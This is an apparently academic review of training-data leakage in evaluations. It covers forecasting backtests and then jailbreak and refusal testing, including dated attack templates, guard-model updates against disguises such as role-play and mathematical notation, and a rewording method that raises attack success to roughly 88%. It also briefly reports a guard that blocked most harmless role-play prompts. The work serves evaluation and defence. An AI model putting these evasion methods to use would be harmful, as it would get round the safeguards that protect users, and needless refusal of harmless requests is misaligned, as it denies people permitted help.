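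The approach behind MaxxBench is easier to adapt. In code, a small change to the task makes the memorized solution wrong. Rewording an attack doesn't make a memorized refusal wrong, because the model should refuse both versions. To do that, the evaluator has to put a harmless request inside the familiar attack string, the test that the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 failed.

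## What forecasting benchmarks show about before-and-after comparisons

Researchers who test language models as forecasters also compare scores from before and after a training cutoff, and they have studied this comparison closely. The fairest test of a forecaster is to ask about future events and wait, but that can take months or years. Most researchers therefore use backtesting, in which they choose a past date and ask the model to predict later events whose outcomes are now known. The model is supposed to use only information available on that date, but its training data may include the outcome, so a correct forecast may just be recall.

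Telling a model to ignore what it has learned doesn't solve this. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, gave GPT-5 multiple-choice questions about past US economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. When they told it to answer as of the month before each event, the share of answers in which it claimed to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy stayed at about 75%, compared with about 27% for guessing. For example, when asked to predict Intel's closing share price for January 2021 as of December 2020, GPT-5 denied knowing the price but picked the exact figure, 55.51.

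### How outcomes leak into a backtest

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe several less obvious leaks. One comes from choosing only questions that have already resolved. Suppose a backtest run in 2025 includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. Given the date of the backtest, a model can infer that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and a yes could not have resolved yet. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another could be answered this way. Questions written afterwards from news reports can also hint at their answers, because nobody would have thought to ask in advance whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular street in Detroit.

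Search engines can leak outcomes even when the evaluator limits them to older pages, because pages are updated without getting new dates and current knowledge affects how results are ranked. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, the first result had the wrong date and the second explained the Electoral College, which few people connected with that date until 2021. A search for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 prominently displayed the city's virology institute.

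Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, measured how much models' forecasts relied on information from after the forecast date. They split each model's written reasoning into claims, weighted each claim by its effect on the forecast, and checked whether anyone could have known it at the time. The 827 questions resolved after the cutoffs of all three models tested, so later information was unlikely to come from training. Less than 1% of the weighted reasoning relied on later information without search, compared with 16.7% to 18.5% with date-limited search.

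Stated cutoff dates are also a weak point, because a model may have information about later events. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the model responded that it did not know when President Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023. When its instructions gave the cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered November 15. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that this may have been a guess, because the press had already discussed a November visit in October. A developer's standing instructions can also reveal later events. Those for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024.

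A model can also match human forecasters by copying them. On the prediction site Manifold, people had been betting since May 2023 on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025, so their odds could easily be in the training data. Training a model to forecast can leak answers too, if the questions are in the wrong order. If the model is trained on who won an election before it has to predict who will win the primaries, it already has most of the answer. Sorting the questions by date prevents this, but then the model trains only on short-range forecasts.

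### A check that clean models fail

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tried the usual before-and-after check on five leading models that should have passed. The questions came from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, and for each model the researchers kept only those that resolved at least 30 days after its documented cutoff. The score on each question was

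s = (c − Y)² − (P − Y)².

Here Y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, P is the model's probability, and c is the probability given by a crowd of human forecasters. Each squared term is a Brier score, a measure of error, so s is positive when the model is more accurate than the crowd. Zhang and Stadie split each model's questions at the median date and subtracted the later half's average score from the earlier half's.

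Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061, so an auditor using the usual check would have flagged all four. The fifth, MiniMax-M3, had a gap of only 0.017, but it had the latest cutoff and so the shortest test period. When the researchers restricted the comparison to that period, March to July 2026, for all five models, every gap fell to between 0.001 and 0.017. The gaps seem to depend mostly on the length of the period the questions cover.

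Zhang and Stadie take this as support for the documented cutoffs, but the shorter period can't fully rule out leakage. It starts three months after GPT-5.5's documented cutoff, so if the training data had run a month or two past that cutoff, restricting the period would have removed the leaked questions too. Starting at each model's release date would have been safer. Undisclosed data is a less likely explanation for GPT-5, because its original period began in late 2024 and a few leaked months would probably have been a small part of it.

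If none of the models had seen the outcomes, something else must have helped them on the earlier questions. Zhang and Stadie separate a backtest score into skill, recency and leakage. Skill is what the evaluator wants to measure. Recency is legitimate knowledge that depends on how close a question is to the cutoff. For example, a model trained through June has more relevant training data for questions about July's politics than for questions about the following May's. Leakage is memory of the outcome. Recency and leakage both favor earlier questions, so either can produce a before-and-after gap.

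### Why more questions do not help

Let m be a model's average error on questions at a given distance from its cutoff. Let m₀ be its honest error, the error it would have made using legitimate information only, and let L be the amount by which leakage lowered it. Then

m = m₀ − L.

Suppose that leakage never raises the average error, and that it is zero after the cutoff. The inflation B is the average of L over the questions from before the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie prove that the scores alone allow B to be anything in the interval

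0 ≤ B ≤ 1 − (average m before the cutoff).

A Brier score can't exceed 1, so the error before the cutoff would be somewhere between the observed error, m, and 1 without leakage. Any value in that range is consistent with m, because some amount of leakage would account for the difference.

Asking more questions gives a more precise estimate of m, but the auditor needs to know m₀, which they can't work out from this model's scores before the cutoff. Similarly, you can't find two numbers from their difference alone, however precisely you measure it.

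For a model with an average error of 0.15 before its cutoff, the inflation could be from 0 to 0.85. The upper end is absurd because the honest model would have to be certain and wrong every time. If we assume that the honest model would do no worse than answering 50% to every question, which scores 0.25, the range narrows to 0 to 0.10. But the data don't establish that assumption, and the range still includes zero.

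The result also applies to models that pass the check, because leakage can be hidden if the older questions happen to be harder.

### What a partial memory is worth

A model may only half remember an outcome, or have read something that merely hinted at it. Zhang and Stadie represent this as a mixture of the honest forecast H and the true outcome Y:

P = (1 − w)H + wY.

The weight w is 0 if nothing leaked and 1 if the model has fully memorized the answer. Subtracting Y from both sides gives

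P − Y = (1 − w)(H − Y).

Squaring this gives an error of (1 − w)²b, where b = (H − Y)² is the honest error on that question. Leakage has therefore lowered the error by

b − (1 − w)²b = b(1 − (1 − w)²).

At w = 0.5, the bracket is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so half the weight gives 75% of the full effect. A weight of 0.3 gives 51%. For example, if the honest forecast was 40% and the event happened, its squared error is 0.6² = 0.36. Moving halfway to the truth raises the forecast to 70% and cuts the error to 0.3² = 0.09, a reduction of 0.27 out of a possible 0.36. Squared error falls fastest when the forecast is far from the truth, so the first steps toward the answer reduce it most.

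The 75% figure holds only for squared error. On a pass-or-fail test, suppose a model recalls the solution with probability w and otherwise solves the problem with probability p. Recall then inflates the expected pass rate by w(1 − p), so halving w halves the inflation.

The formula also implies that leakage matters most when the honest forecast is badly wrong. If the honest forecast was 90% and the event happened, b is 0.01, so even perfect memory of the outcome can't lower b by more than 0.01.

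Zhang and Stadie tested the formula by training two copies of an open Qwen model on the same 95 million tokens of text, mixed with news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. They left the outcomes in one copy's documents as a deliberate leak and removed them from the other's. The number of documents giving a question's outcome ranged from 0 to 64. The copy trained with the outcomes had no advantage on questions with no such documents. One document lowered its error by about 0.01 compared with the other copy, and 64 lowered it by 0.063.

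At 64 documents, the inflation was 0.128 in the fifth of questions with the largest honest errors and 0.010 in the fifth with the smallest, which broadly fits the formula. But sorting by error uses the outcomes, which can exaggerate the contrast. The researchers also sorted the questions by how uncertain the crowd had been beforehand. The formula predicted about twice as much inflation in the most uncertain third as in the others, but the actual inflation was 0.053 in that third and 0.068 in each of the other two. The model apparently made less use of what it had read on the harder questions. An auditor therefore can't rely on the crowd's uncertainty to find the questions where leakage caused the most inflation.

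### A jump at the cutoff

An auditor who wants to measure leakage needs some information from outside the scores, and Zhang and Stadie describe two kinds that are enough. The first is the exact date of the cutoff, which allows a method that economists call regression discontinuity. The auditor takes questions that resolved shortly before and shortly after the cutoff, say within 90 days, and estimates the average error as the date approaches the cutoff from each side. The difference is the jump:

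J = (error just after the cutoff) − (error just before it).

The method assumes that, without leakage, a model's error would change smoothly across the cutoff. This is reasonable for the effect of recency, because a model's general knowledge of the world goes out of date gradually. Its memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff, so a sudden rise in error there measures how much leakage reduced error just before it. The assumption fails if the mix of questions also changes on that date.

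A jump measures leakage only at the cutoff, and it tends to be too small. Few people have written about events from the last weeks before a cutoff, so the model has had less chance to memorize them than older events. Some events just after the cutoff are also nearly settled before it, such as an election with decisive polls. A small jump therefore doesn't rule out more leakage on older events. Estimating the total leakage from the jump requires projecting the error without leakage backwards from after the cutoff. When Zhang and Stadie tried this on LiveCodeBench's dated coding problems, the estimates for one version of GPT-4o ranged from −0.175 to +0.102, depending on the curve and period they used.

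In the planted test, the jump was 0.052 for the informed copy and 0.012 for the other. The method found the leak at the right date but overstated its effect, since the true average inflation was 0.024. Part of the excess arose because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", which made the informed copy lean toward "no" on every question. This added little to its error before the cutoff but more afterwards, when more of the answers were "yes". A jump can therefore include effects of the leaked material besides remembered answers.

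### A clean control model

The other kind of outside information is a second model that has not seen any of the outcomes. The method is known as difference-in-differences. The auditor asks both models the same questions, from before and after the target model's cutoff, and calculates how much each model's average error rises from the earlier questions to the later ones. The control's rise can't come from leakage, so it measures recency and any change in difficulty. Subtracting it from the target's rise gives the inflation:

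B = (target's rise) − (control's rise).

If the target's error rises by 0.06 and the control's by 0.04, the inflation is 0.02. The auditor adds this 0.02 to the target's measured error on the earlier questions.

This method assumes that, without leakage, both models' errors would have risen by the same amount as questions got further from the target's cutoff, even if one model is more accurate overall. A weak or very old control may lose hardly any accuracy, so the target's normal loss would be mistaken for leakage. Zhang and Stadie's estimate for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was 0.020 with GPT-5 as the control and 0.055 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they included as a deliberately bad match. Neither estimate differed significantly from zero.

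With GPT-5 as the control, none of the five tested models showed significant leakage. MiniMax-M3 had a significant gap of 0.039 before the adjustment, but it disappeared afterward. However, the tests could easily have missed leakage. They could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.046 to 0.098, depending on the model, and the leakage the researchers planted averaged 0.024. The researchers also split the questions at July 2025, which falls within Qwen3.5's likely training period, so leakage spread evenly over that period would have canceled out.

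They did find one likely case of leakage by combining the two methods. ForecastBench keeps forecasts that GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1 submitted before the events resolved, so those forecasts can't contain leaked outcomes. GPT-5.5's advantage over them dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). Only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff, and a test at April 2026, where there was no cutoff, also found a significant change of 0.030. But no change at a date without a cutoff exceeded 0.048, so there was probably some leakage, though its size is uncertain.

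### Paraphrase probes

Zhang and Stadie also describe a probe that can detect leakage but not measure it. The auditor asks each question in several wordings and averages the forecasts to reduce the effect of any one wording. The probe then checks whether the average forecast P is related to the remaining error, Y − P, whereas a paraphrase holdout compares scores between wordings.

A well-calibrated honest forecast has no such relation, because otherwise the forecaster could use it to improve. A partly leaked forecast leans toward the truth but not far enough. When the answer is yes, the forecast is higher than it would otherwise be and still too low, so P and Y − P tend to rise together. If the honest forecast equals the crowd's forecast c, the crowd is well calibrated, and w is the same for every question, their covariance is

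w(1 − w) × (average of c(1 − c)).

The probe can't distinguish a small leak from a large one. The factor w(1 − w) is 0.16 for both w = 0.2 and w = 0.8, but the inflation is 36% of the full effect at w = 0.2 and 96% at w = 0.8. At w = 1, the forecast equals the outcome, so there is no error and the covariance is zero, as it is for a clean model. The jump at the cutoff is largest at w = 1, so the two methods complement each other.

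The probe also needs well-calibrated forecasts, but language models tend to be overconfident. In the planted test, the raw covariance was negative everywhere, and the probe detected the leak only after the researchers corrected for overconfidence and compared the two copies. On real questions, the result depended on which correction they used.

### Stated and measured cutoffs

Both remedies depend on knowing when a model's training data ends, and recent measurements show that stated dates are more reliable for some models than for others. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) has 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, about financial facts that first became public in that month. The researchers fitted a curve to each model's monthly accuracy that starts at a high level, declines steadily and then stays at a low level. The table compares the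 first month at the low level with the developer's stated knowledge cutoff. The last column gives the range of the middle 90% of estimates from resampling the questions.

| Model | Stated cutoff | First month at the low level | Range when resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 16, 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
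| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March to July 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 |

Li and colleagues describe Sol's boundary as four months later than its stated cutoff and Astra's as two months later. This slightly overstates the mismatch, because a model with full knowledge through April should first score low in May. Sol's boundary is therefore three months later than expected, and Astra's is one. Sol's date is also uncertain. The method requires two months of low scores, and Sol's questions ended in July, so June was the latest month it could return. Only a third of the resampled estimates gave June for Sol, compared with 97% for Astra.

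Other models' knowledge seems to end well before the stated date. Qian and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, ten quarters before its stated cutoff of December 2023, but GPT-5's knowledge ended in the third quarter of 2024, as stated. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) tested models on monthly economic data and found that their knowledge stopped as much as eight months before the stated dates. However, the earlier Llama 3.1 70B's recall of past outcomes ended exactly at Meta's reported cutoff. The measured date probably depends on what the evaluator asks, since Qian and colleagues asked for precise figures and Jia asked only for the direction of an outcome.

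Training data can also extend past a measured boundary. Anthropic gives February 2025 as Haiku 4.5's knowledge cutoff, which matches the measurement, but says that the training data runs to July 2025. The model may have memorized some items from those five months even though its average score on them was already low. An auditor looking for leakage needs the later date, because with the earlier one some of the supposedly clean questions may be leaked, which would tend to make both the before-and-after gap and the jump too small.

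The safest date to use is the model's release date, since a model can't have trained on anything later unless the developer updates it. This excludes every question from between the cutoff and the release, but that is sometimes hard to avoid. OpenAI gives Astra's knowledge cutoff as April 30, 2026, but says it collected some of the training data as late as August 6. It released the model on September 3.

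## Testing defenses on attacks newer than their training data

Few public collections of attacks record when each attack appeared, so safety researchers can rarely compare scores by date. Piet and colleagues built one that does, with about 3,900 attack prompts and 19,650 harmless ones from February to December 2023, and used it to test attack detectors.

### How the attacks got their dates

About 3,000 of the attacks come from JailbreakChat, a website where users posted reusable attack templates and voted on whether they worked. The team recovered the votes for 76 templates from 188 archived copies of the site. They dated each template to the day it received the most net upvotes.

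Votes don't show how often people used a template, so the team simulated usage by drawing ten attacks at random for each day. In about half the draws, they favored the templates with the most votes, to represent novices who use well-known templates. In the rest, they favored templates whose votes were rising, to represent users who follow the latest attacks. They put a different harmful request into each attack so that a detector couldn't score well by memorizing the requests.

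The other 900 or so attacks come mainly from Shen and colleagues' collection of community prompts. Piet and colleagues sorted these by hand, because many prompts marked as attacks were single-purpose stories that couldn't be used with other requests. The harmless prompts come from WildChat.

The day a template received the most votes shows roughly when it became popular, which is useful to a company defending a product. That date is less useful for working out what a model could have trained on, because the template may have been public for weeks by then.

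### Retraining on the detector's own labels

The detector whose misses rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months was a small Llama model that the team fine-tuned on the first month of data and then left unchanged. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, its misses averaged about 4%. Weekly retraining cut the average to 0.3%. Each week, the current detector, rather than a person, labeled the latest prompts, and the team trained the next detector on those labels. Training on the true labels instead gave the same result.

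A detector that receives true labels can keep up by memorizing each new template soon after it appears, but one that learns from its own labels can't, because any template it misses goes into the training data as harmless. It has to recognize most early uses of a new template before it has any labeled examples. The 0.3% result is therefore evidence that the detector generalizes somewhat from each week's attacks to the next, and it suggests that the attacks people shared in 2023 changed slowly.

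This method depends on a good initial setup. When the team used only one week of hand-labeled data and a looser threshold, the detector missed 2.7% of attacks with weekly retraining. With monthly retraining it missed 4.4%, barely better than the 4.5% it missed without retraining. With true labels, it missed 0.2% on either schedule.

### How new the later attacks were

The 3,000 attacks from JailbreakChat use only 76 templates, so the average template appears about 40 times with different requests. Popular templates keep their votes, so the simulation can keep drawing them long after the first month. The later test data therefore mix old and new templates, and the 5.5% is an average over both.

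The miss rate on new templates could be much higher. If 80% of the last month's attacks used templates from the training month, and the detector still missed only 0.2% of those, it would have missed about 27% of the rest. Piet and colleagues report misses by date, not by template age, so the real figure could be well above or below this.

The detector may also have had some exposure to the later attacks during pretraining. Its fine-tuning data stopped after the first month, but it was built on a 2024 Llama model, whose pretraining data could include anything posted in 2023. Such exposure would tend to make the measured decline too small.

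The study also covers a narrow range of attacks. Each one fits in a single message, people wrote them all by hand, and Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector or adapt to it. When the team tested two families of program-generated attacks that were missing from the data, the retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of those that obtained harmful answers. The finding that shared attacks change slowly therefore applies to what users were doing in 2023, and a new technique can appear suddenly.

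A monitor that ignores wording did better on these attacks, catching 51% and 79%. It separates the exploit from the harmful request, tries the exploit with ten other harmful requests, and checks whether a small chat model answers them. On the main data it was less accurate than the retrained detector, missing 4.1% of the attacks that had obtained harmful answers while flagging 1% of harmless prompts. But its performance stayed constant over the ten months, as expected, since it tests what an attack does.

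### A guard model updated for six threats

More recent evidence comes from a small commercial guard model that Sangfor, a Chinese security company, put into service on March 30, 2026. Sangfor then updated the guard for new threats, and *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) follows six of them. Three are ways of disguising a request, and three are harmful subjects that the guard had not covered.

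For each update, staff confirm the threat and supply at least 30 examples. Other models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training prompts, and an automatic check keeps those hardest for the current guard, plus a sample of the easier ones. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of harmful prompts the guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Threat, in order of update | Original guard | Just before its own update | Just after | After all six updates |
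|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation about physical dangers | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

Training the guard on new threats barely changed its performance on old ones. After every update, its score on each earlier threat was within 1.5 points of the score it had reached when that threat was new. This is probably because Ming and colleagues retrain the guard from the same base model each time, using all the data kept so far.

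Updates for other threats helped much less than a threat's own update. Five updates for other threats raised the score on mathematical notation by about 11 points, and the update for mathematical notation added another 28. Training on a technique carried over well to new attacks that used it. The final guard scored between 92 and 97 on test sets the team built from three published attacks, which use the same disguises but were not in the training data.

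The threats were all new to the guard, but three were published attacks from 2023, 2025 and February 2026, before the guard went into service. Ming and colleagues chose the threats because they had got past the version in use, so the low early scores don't measure how well the guard would do on a fair sample of new attacks.

The original guard's score on role-play has a different explanation. It caught 97.4% of the harmful prompts but also blocked 66.9% of the harmless ones, apparently because it treated role-play itself as a sign of harm. The update cut the share of harmless prompts blocked to 1.7% and left the share of harmful prompts caught almost unchanged. An evaluator who measured only missed attacks would have overlooked both the problem and the improvement.

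Each update took 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of staff work. From April to June 2026, the same process handled 14 of the 15 threats that needed an update. The product's training data therefore had no fixed end date, which makes it hard to test the product on attacks newer than that data.

### Which cutoff matters

The pretraining cutoff is a reasonable guide to which dated programming problems a model could have seen, but for refusals the relevant date is usually the end of safety training. Safety training comes after pretraining and can include attacks from months after the developer's stated knowledge cutoff. Developers rarely publish the date it ended. Zhang and Stadie's methods assume no fine-tuning after the cutoff, so an evaluator who applied them to refusals would need to use the end of safety training as the cutoff.

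Even the date when pretraining ended is often unknown. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), a study of whether models recall economic outcomes, had a documented training cutoff for only one of its modern models. For the others, the researchers knew only that training ended before release.

As in forecasting, using too early a training cutoff date hides memorization. Suppose a model refuses every attack it trained on and complies with 30% of all others. If half of the supposedly new attacks were in its safety training data, the measured attack success rate on the new set will be 15%, and the measured generalization gap will be half its true size.

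An attack's publication date can also make it seem newer than a model's training data when it isn't. Researchers sometimes tell developers about an attack before publishing it, so a model may have trained on an attack that became public only after the model's release. Users can also share an attack privately for some time before anyone posts it. However, developers don't necessarily train on every public attack, so publication doesn't guarantee even a memorized refusal. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that an attack published for one model still worked unchanged on its successor.

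### Changes after release

Using the release date instead is safe only if nobody changes the model afterwards, and companies do change the models they host. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) explains that providers update a model's weights and safety policies without changing the address customers use to reach it. The model may then start refusing requests it used to answer, so an attack that fails in December may have worked in October, before an unannounced update.

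Public records seldom show exactly what changed in a model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) surveyed nine companies that offer access to their own models. All nine use dated or numbered model names, and eight publish release notes, but only two flag changes that matter for safety. None publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model it serves is the one in its safety evaluation. DeepSeek kept one model name for nineteen months while the model behind it changed through ten documented releases.

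A dated model name helps, but it may not reflect changes to the rest of the product. A company can add a classifier or change the model's standing instructions without changing its weights, and either could block a new attack. Abraham and Bucknall's survey measured public disclosure, so it doesn't show how often companies make such changes.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) provides some evidence of how often hosted models change. The researchers queried 189 hosted endpoints every hour for more than four months and tracked the probabilities that each model gave to a single piece of output text. They found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints. All but three affected models with public weights, which users might expect to be stable. A shift in these probabilities doesn't show what changed, so many of the 37 may have had no effect on refusals. Evaluators can avoid such changes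 in open models by downloading the weights and running them locally.

For closed models, the evaluator can run the old and new attacks on the same day and repeat both later. A difference between the two dates doesn't prove that the model was patched because, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out, an unchanged model answers differently from one run to the next, and the judge also makes errors. If an attack succeeds on 30 of 100 requests in one run, the difference between two runs of an unchanged model has a standard error of up to 6.5 percentage points, so a fall from 30% to 20% could easily be chance.

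Averages can also hide a real patch. The same researchers trained a model on harmful advice to change its behavior, and found that the change would not have shown up in a single overall score because it affected only some kinds of behavior. A patch for one popular attack would likewise barely change an average over 50 attacks, so the evaluator needs to compare results attack by attack.

### New attacks are chosen because they work

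People tend to share only attacks that work on current models, because the others aren't worth sharing. New attacks are therefore a selected sample, and this selection can create a generalization gap without any memorization. Programming contests don't select problems this way, since organizers don't throw out a problem just because the latest model can solve it.

A model can fail more often on new attacks than on old ones without having memorized the old ones. For example, a model that has never trained on attacks might comply with 5% of the attack strings that people write. If users try 200 strings on it and share only the 10 that work, a test set of these new strings would have a success rate of 100%. The old set might consist of strings that beat an earlier model with quite different weaknesses, so that they work on this one only 5% of the time. The gap between the two sets would then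 be 95 points.

Real models share many weaknesses, so the effect should be smaller in practice, but it can still be large. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured something similar with ordinary language tests. For each of 18 models, they filtered out the items that a simple classifier could answer from that model's internal representations. One of the tests, MNLI, asks whether one sentence follows from another. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full test, but no model scored above 45% on the items that remained after filtering with one of the strongest models.

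Filtering lowered scores especially far for models built from the same pretrained model as the one used for filtering, and the ranking of models changed with the choice of filter. If people collect new attacks by trying them on one company's chatbot, that chatbot will probably look worse than its competitors, and worse than it would on a fair sample of attacks.

The filtered sets also contained more items on which human annotators had disagreed. New attacks could have the same problem, because a borderline request, or an answer that the judge wrongly counts as harmful, makes an attack look successful, and people are more likely to share attacks that look successful.

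Selection bias is less of a problem for the detector that Piet and colleagues trained, because users voted for templates that worked on chatbots, not for ones that got past the detector. The rise in the detector's misses is therefore a fairer measure of how attacks change over time than the same rise would be in a chatbot that users were actively attacking. It is also weaker evidence of how a detector would perform once attackers start trying to evade it.

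### Comparing with an older model

The difference-in-differences method from forecasting can show how much of a gap comes from new attacks being stronger in general. The evaluator runs the same old and new attacks on the target model and on a control model whose training ended before either set existed. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Model | Success of old attacks | Success of new attacks | Change |
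|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 4% | 30% | 26 points |
| Control | 45% | 55% | 10 points |

The control's rise of 10 points can't come from memorization. The target's rise exceeds it by

(30 − 4) − (55 − 45) = 16 points.

If the target's attack success rate would also have risen by 10 points without training on the old attacks, those attacks would have succeeded 20% of the time. With the training, they succeeded 4% of the time. Protection that carried over equally to the new attacks cancels out of this calculation, so the 16-point difference estimates the extra protection that applies only to the old attacks.

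The evaluator could also compare odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. From old attacks to new ones, the odds rise by a factor of about 10.3 for the target and 1.49 for the control. The ratio of the two is

[(0.30/0.70) ÷ (0.04/0.96)] ÷ [(0.55/0.45) ÷ (0.45/0.55)] ≈ 6.9.

A ratio of 1 would mean no excess. On this scale, the old attacks would have succeeded about 22% of the time without the extra protection, close to the 20% estimated by subtraction.

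The two scales don't always agree so well. Suppose that new attacks succeed against the target only 8% of the time, with the other figures unchanged. Subtraction gives an excess of −6 points, which suggests no memorization, but the odds ratio is 1.4, which suggests a little. Subtraction also implies that the old attacks would otherwise have succeeded −2% of the time, which is impossible. It is therefore a poor assumption that both models' success rates would change by the same number of points when one is near zero and the other near 50%.

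Economists have the same difficulty. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of the method, explains that two groups that would have changed by the same amount in ordinary units generally would not have changed by the same amount in logarithms. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, advise researchers to justify the scale they use unless special conditions hold. Odds seem the better choice for refusals because they can't imply a rate below 0% or above 100%, but two models' odds might not change by the same factor.

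The scale also affects how certain the result looks. If each of the four rates comes from 100 independent attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the excess runs from about −1 to 33 points, which includes zero. The interval for the odds ratio runs from about 2 to 23, which excludes 1. Attempts that share a template are not independent, so a test built from a few dozen templates would have wider intervals.

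Several other assumptions have to hold:

- Neither the developer nor a hosting company has updated the control since its training ended.
- The target trained on the old attacks, or at least could have, and not on the new ones.
- Both models get the same harmful requests and the same number of attempts, and the judge is equally accurate on both.
- Without memorization, both models would have changed equally from the old attacks to the new ones, on the chosen scale.

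As in forecasting, an old control can easily break the last of these. If the new attacks use a code that only recent models can read, they will fail on the control because it can't read them. Its rise will then be too small and the excess too large. In the example, if a control that could read the code rose by 20 points, the excess would be only 6. Zhang and Stadie reduced this risk in forecasting by choosing the control whose scores changed over time most like the target's on questions that neither could have memorized. Doing the same for refusals would require attacks that the evaluator knows the target never trained on.

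The way attacks are selected violates the same assumption, even with a well-matched control. People choose new attacks that work on current models, which include the target but not the control. The new attacks should therefore work better on the target even if it has memorized nothing. Some of the 16 points could come from this selection, but the four success rates aren't enough to determine how many.

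## Reworded and newly written harmful prompts

An evaluator who can't find out when an attack appeared or what a model trained on can still reword known harmful requests or write new ones. If the model refuses the old prompt but answers the new one, the new wording may have been unfamiliar. It may also have made the harm harder to recognize or changed the request slightly. Two studies report drops of more than 50 points on such prompts, but it is hard to tell from either study which of these happened.

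### Near-duplicates in AdvBench

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) first checked the test sets for near-duplicate requests. They converted each of AdvBench's 520 requests to an embedding and compared them using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. More than 45% of the requests had a near-duplicate at a threshold of 0.95, and more than 11% had one at 0.99. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of GSM8K. HarmBench was less repetitive, with 16% duplicates at 0.85.

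The figures for 0.85 slightly exaggerate how similar AdvBench's requests are. The requests are short commands, many with the same opening words, and a shared opening raises the similarity of two requests even when the rest differs. Golchin and Wetter chose an embedding model that should reduce this problem, but GSM8K's longer, more varied word problems would still score lower. The figures for 0.95 and above are more convincing.

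When the researchers kept one request from each group of duplicates, using a threshold of 0.9, AdvBench shrank from 520 requests to 207. A model that refuses one request in a group will probably refuse the others, so the full list contains much less information than 520 independent requests would. If a model refuses either all or none of the requests in each group, treating the 520 as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of at least √(520/207), or about 1.6.

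Duplicates also weaken held-out tests. If someone split AdvBench at random, trained on one half and tested on the other, each test request with a near-identical partner would have at least an even chance of having one in the training half. At least 22% of the test requests would therefore have a near copy in the training data. *SafeInt*, for example, took both its training and its test attacks from AdvBench.

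### Requests without the incriminating language

Like Galisai and colleagues, Golchin and Wetter think that the requests in standard tests are too blunt. AdvBench and HarmBench are full of openly incriminating words and phrases, but people with bad intentions seldom announce them. They told GPT-5.1 to remove such language from each request while keeping its purpose and details, then gave ten models the original requests and one reworded version of each. The table shows average attack success rates.

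| Request list | Requests tested | Original wording | Reworded once |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% |

The researchers developed the rewording on the first two lists only, so the StrongREJECT result shows that it works on other requests too. Each figure comes from a single attempt per request, so repeated attempts can't explain the rise, as they might for the headline figure in the past-tense study. When the researchers reworded the failed requests again, using up to five rewordings per request in all, success reached at least 90% for every model on every list.

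A model's compliance rate on the original prompts poorly predicted its rate on the reworded ones. On HarmBench, GPT-4o complied with 0.5% of the original requests and Grok 4 with 36%. After the rewording, GPT-4o complied with 89%, the highest rate of any model, and Grok 4 with 80%. None of the ten models tested is a current flagship, and the researchers turned reasoning off or down where they could. The results are therefore little evidence of how models would respond if they could reason long enough to compare a request with a policy.

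Golchin and Wetter conclude that refusals are "largely driven by the presence of triggering cues", their term for the incriminating language. That goes further than the experiment supports, because the rewriting changed more than vocabulary. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, replacing words and changing nothing else removed between 8% and 24% of refusals. That study used different models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the missing words account for only part of a rise of about 80 points.

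### Who judged the answers

GPT-5.1 also judged the answers. It rated how unsafe each one was and how practical it would be in the real world, and an answer to a reworded request counted as a success only if it passed on both scales. The judge received a description of the original request's purpose, with instructions to rate an answer as safer if it no longer served that purpose. This is a sensible precaution, since a rewording that lost the purpose should then count as a failed attack. But the same model wrote the rewordings and judged their success, and a judge given the purpose may find it in an answer where someone else would not.

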